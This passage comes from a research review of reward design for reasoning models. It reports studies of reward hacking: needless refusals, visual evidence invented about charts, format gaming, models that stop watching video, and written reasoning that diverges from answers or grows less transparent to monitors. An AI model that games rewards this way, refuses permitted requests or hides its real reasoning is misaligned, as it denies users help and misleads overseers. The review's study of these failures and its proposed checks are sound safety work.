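- The third adds credit for naming things in the image, and a penalty for words found in neither the reference nor a list of what the image shows.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged whether each response was a case of hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply. These are the rates on test questions with clear-cut labels:

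| Model size | Refusal reward | With reference words | With image words too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but increasing model size didn't make up for a bad reward. With the refusal reward, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than its responses from before reinforcement learning. With the second reward, responses improved slightly on average, but 26.4% of them still got worse.

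### Refusals, invented evidence and empty format

Yao and colleagues describe three patterns of hacking. The first is needless refusal, which the design of the refusal reward helps explain. A refusal earns 3 points on a risky question and loses 1.5 on a harmless one, while an answer loses 3 points on a risky question and earns 1.5 on a harmless one. An unsure model therefore scores better on average by refusing whenever the chance that the question is risky is above one third. In the clear-cut training set, 36% of the questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would earn more by refusing everything. A penalty of 0.01 per word also favours a short refusal over a useful answer.

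Borderline questions made the hacking worse. The refusal reward gives 2 points for refusing these questions and 0.5 for answering them, although the reference responses answer them with a safety note. When Yao and colleagues added such questions to the training and test sets, the smallest model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

The second pattern is invented visual evidence, as when a model gives the right answer about a chart but makes up what it saw there. Rewarding words about the image increased hacking at all four model sizes compared with the second reward. The difference is only about seven responses out of 320 for the smallest model, but the consistent increase across sizes suggests it is real. Matching words doesn't show whether a response uses the image. The formula also gives the most credit for the first few matches, so naming one item from a list of 19 earns 23% of full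 credit.

Yao and colleagues had a vision-language model judge whether responses to chart questions were grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual rewards help only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison changed the task as well as the verifier. The same model also appears to have both judged the responses for the reward and counted the hacking, so some of the gain could come from the trained model learning to produce responses that this judge rates highly.

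In the third pattern, the model learns the rewarded format with little gain in accuracy. When the chart reward covered only format, the reward rose 4.7-fold in training while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. In a harsher test, one stock apology earned 5 points and nearly every other response lost at least 1, whatever the question. GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% on this test, compared with 67% to 68% for a rival algorithm, RLOO. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was the slowest of the three algorithms tested to raise the reward, so it might learn more slowly from a good reward too.

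They also report that hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen in training, and present this as proof that training creates new failures. But this doesn't show whether the model already failed on the same questions before training. The ratings of responses before and after training are better evidence of whether the failures are new.

### When a model stops using the video

Training on answers alone can also weaken a model's use of what it sees. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B on questions about videos and repeatedly tested it on different ones, shuffling the frames and counting how often the answer stayed the same. It stayed the same 75% to 78% of the time for the first 16 updates, then jumped to 91% by about the 24th. A second run with a different random seed showed the same jump.

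Xu then added a penalty for answers that were right but didn't change when the frames were shuffled. The last column below subtracts those answers from all the right ones:

| Penalty | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Accuracy | Right answers that shuffling changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 17% |

Xu attributes the lost accuracy mostly to the penalty removing lucky guesses. The reward formula is another possible explanation. A right answer in the proper format earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0.1. With a penalty of 1, a right answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, so the model would score higher by answering wrongly. This is a bad incentive for any question that a single frame can answer, such as the colour of a car, because a model that watched carefully would give the same answer in any frame order.

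The penalty worked better when it was applied early. Xu restarted training from three points and applied the penalty of 1 for 50 updates each time. Unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the jump, but remained between 78% and 88% when it started after the model had settled. These results come from one model and one kind of test, but they suggest checking for lost visual dependence from the first few updates.

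### Rewarding only what a program can compare

One way to make a step reward harder to exploit is to ignore the prose. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, have the policy model end each step with a result in a box, such as a number or a short phrase. A program compares these with the results in a reference solution, going through both in order and using each reference result at most once. The reward is

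0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × matched share × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

The matched share is the proportion of steps whose result matches, and the other terms are 1 or 0. Consistency means the last step's result agrees with the final answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10, however good its steps are. A right answer in the proper format earns 0.35 if no steps match and 1.21 if all do.

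Repeating a correct result doesn't help, because the repeat adds a step without adding a match. But the formula doesn't require the model to cover the whole reference. If the reference ends with the final answer, a one-step chain that states only that answer gets the full score. A builder who uses this reward should watch for chains getting shorter, or also score how much of the reference each chain covers. The reference can also contain errors, because its step labels come from the VisualPRM data, which labels a false step correct if even one of 16 continuations reaches the right answer by luck.

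Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 4.4 points for models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training also included 5,000 worked solutions and exercises in spotting errors. Li, Sun and Zhao tested the method without some of the exercises, but never removed only the step reward, so the step reward's share of the gain is unknown.

### Grading steps with a rubric

*Genesis* (2026) has a judge model score each chain for logical validity, completeness and consistency, and combines these scores with rewards for format and the final answer, giving the answer the largest weight. A judge model can recognise valid steps that no matching program could, but it can also make errors that the policy model could exploit.

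Unlike StructReward's tests, this one isolates the step reward. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with the rubric and once with a standard answer-based reward:

| Benchmark | Answer-based reward | With the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| ZeroBench subquestions | 28.4% | 29.9% |
| EMMA | 45.2% | 46.5% |
| MMMU | 75.2% | 75.4% |
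| MathVista | 82.2% | 82.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 66.4% | 66.5% |

The average gain is 0.9 points. On MMMU-Pro, the full system beat the original model by 18.6 points, but the system without the rubric achieved nearly all of that gain. At least for answer accuracy, a builder would get more from improving the training data than from improving the rubric.

### Multiplying instead of adding

If a reward simply adds credit for the answer and credit for the steps, a model can raise one and neglect the other. Barrios and Jin tried to prevent this with their Causal Process Reward. Let *F* be the F1 score for how well the steps match a reference list:

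reward for a right answer = 0.65 + 0.35 × *F*

reward for a wrong answer = 0.3 × 0.35 × *F*

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with several rewards and tested it on CRYSTAL:

| Reward | Accuracy | Match with reference steps |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.9% | 0.480 |
| Answer only | 44.3% | 0.429 |
| Answer and steps, added | 44.9% | 0.426 |
| Causal Process Reward | 41.4% | 0.633 |
| The same, after a first phase without step rewards | 47.5% | 0.633 |

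The step match rose by 32% over the untrained model when training multiplied the two kinds of credit, and fell when training added them. Barrios and Jin attribute the gain to the multiplication. But for right answers their formula is a sum, and a lucky guess with no matching steps still earns 0.65. The multiplication only reduces the credit for good steps that lead to a wrong answer. The additive run also became unstable and ended early, and both successful runs used a technique for reducing conflicts between the two goals. Either difference might explain the result.

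The reward also measured the step match, so the rise in this score shows that training worked as intended but not that the steps became more accurate. The matching program counts loosely similar sentences as matches, including some that contradict each other. The chains grew from 3.7 to 5.1 steps, but the share of steps with a match also rose, from 90% to 96%, so the model did not just pad its chains.

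Answer accuracy is a separate check, and the results were mixed. Training with only the new reward produced fewer correct answers than rewarding only the final answer. The best result came from first training the model to answer correctly, then adding step rewards, with easier reasoning chains before harder ones.

### Rewarding facts about a chart

Some steps in reading a chart are easy to check because the data behind the chart is often available. Sinha and colleagues reward a model for naming the chart type, rebuilding the data table and reasoning in a way that resembles a reference chain. They measure the resemblance with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning.

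Averaging their results over three chart sets unlike the training data shows how much each part contributes:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers directly, no training | 46.8% |
| Writes structured reasoning, no training | 32.2% |
| Rewards for answer, format and length | 34.8% |
| Rewards for chart type and table added | 48.2% |
| Reward for resembling the reference added | 50.0% |

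The chart type and table rewards account for 13.4 points, far more than any other part. The resemblance reward adds less than 2 points here, but it raised GPT-4o's rating of how checkable the chains are from 3.58 to 4.36 out of 5. This reward may mainly improve how the reasoning is laid out.

The table reward doesn't seem to work by producing better tables, however. On four of the five chart sets with published figures, the fully trained model's tables contained more errors than the untrained model's. Yet fewer of the numbers in its reasoning were unsupported. On EvoChart, 18% matched nothing in the reference table, compared with 31% before training. The model may have learned to read the values a question needs while making more mistakes in the rest of the table, but the paper doesn't test this.

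### Rewarding safe reasoning

A reward for safe answers can leave unsafe reasoning in place. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, studied this in text-only models. Their method, SARA, gives responses to harmful requests this reward:

½ × chain safety × early recognition + ½ × answer safety

The early-recognition score depends on the position of the first sentence in which the model identifies the harm and then refuses, stops or changes direction. If that is the fifth sentence of 20, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. If there is no such sentence, the score is 0. For harmless requests, the reward depends on whether the model helps.

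They tested an 8-billion-parameter model with an attack that forces its reasoning to begin with words the attacker chose:

| Reward | Chains that recognise the harm | Safe answers | Chain and answer agree on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| Answer safety | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Chain safety | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Early recognition | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
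| SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |

Rewarding the chain clearly improved agreement under attack. The simpler chain-safety reward achieved most of this gain and also produced more safe answers than SARA. Without an attack, agreement was almost the same with SARA (96.4%) as with the answer reward (96.3%). But SARA reduced needless refusals. Its helpfulness score on difficult but harmless requests was 91.2, compared with 67.6 before training and 67.0 with the answer reward.

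The first column of results is the least independent because the same judge found the recognising sentences for both the training reward and the evaluation. A model could earn full marks for early recognition by learning to open with a stock sentence about refusing. The chain-safety score limits this, and a different guard model measured chain and answer safety in the evaluation.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the safety reward into four parts: an explicit safety assessment in the reasoning, harmless content throughout, agreement between reasoning and answer, and useful advice in the reply. A judge model scores each part. For three of them, it uses guidance that another model wrote for the specific request. They argue that one overall safety score is easier to hack.

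They also try to stop safety training from damaging other skills. Let *s* be the update that safety training calls for and *r* the one that mathematics, coding and similar tasks call for, both written as lists of numbers. If their dot product *s*·*r* is negative, the updates conflict, and the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s*·*r* ÷ |*r*|²) × *r*

If *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2), which is the safety update without the part that worked against the other tasks.

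Sun and colleagues tested text-only models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and report safer responses and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of reasoning ability. Their guarantee holds only approximately, and only for small updates and the skills represented in the sampled tasks. They also choose the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety training, so the skills most at risk may get the least protection.

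### Does the answer depend on the written chain?

The main objection to all these rewards is that they act on what the model writes, which may not be how it reaches its answer. Training could then make the written reasoning look better without fixing the cause of an error. Several findings support this concern. The model's correct answer about the three game consoles contradicted its own description of them, and the models that Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested followed hints they never mentioned.

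Text-only tests by Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues suggest the same thing. When they forced an unsafe opening on Gemma4-8B, the share of chains that recognised the harm fell from 89% to 52%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99% to 97%. In other models, internal activity for harmful and harmless requests differed more just before the answer than just before the reasoning. They attribute this to training that rewards only answers, but it may also reflect the extra text the model has processed by then. These models hadn't gone through SARA, so the comparison doesn't show whether rewarding the chain changes internal activity. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues also cite research in which training pressure made written reasoning less transparent to people monitoring it.

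However, experiments that altered a multimodal model's chain give good evidence that the written chain can strongly influence the answer, even if it leaves out other influences. When Lyu, Shi and Wang inserted false statements into the chain, the errors often carried through to the answer. Ghosal and colleagues prevented most jailbreaks by adding a short safety reminder. Rewarding better steps can therefore change more than the chain's wording.

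Another reply is that a chain can be useful without recording the model's computation. If the chain about the bottles says that the label lists ammonia and that ammonia reacts with bleach, the user can check both claims, however the model arrived at them. Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this by measuring whether a chain made a second model more confident in the right answer. On PlotQA, chains from the untrained model lowered the second model's confidence, and chains from the trained model raised it. On ChartQA, both lowered it overall, although chains from the trained model raised it slightly on a harder part of the dataset.

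This reply works for explanations but not for risk monitoring, where the chain needs to reflect what drives the model's behaviour so that a reader can learn what the model is about to do. A builder can test this by editing one step, for example from "contains no ammonia" to "contains ammonia", and checking whether the answer changes. Running the test before and after training would show whether the reward has weakened the link between chain and answer. The builder should also keep one verifier and a set of human-labelled chains out of training. If the training verifier's scores keep rising while the other verifier's scores stay flat, the model is probably learning to raise the training verifier's scores without reasoning better.
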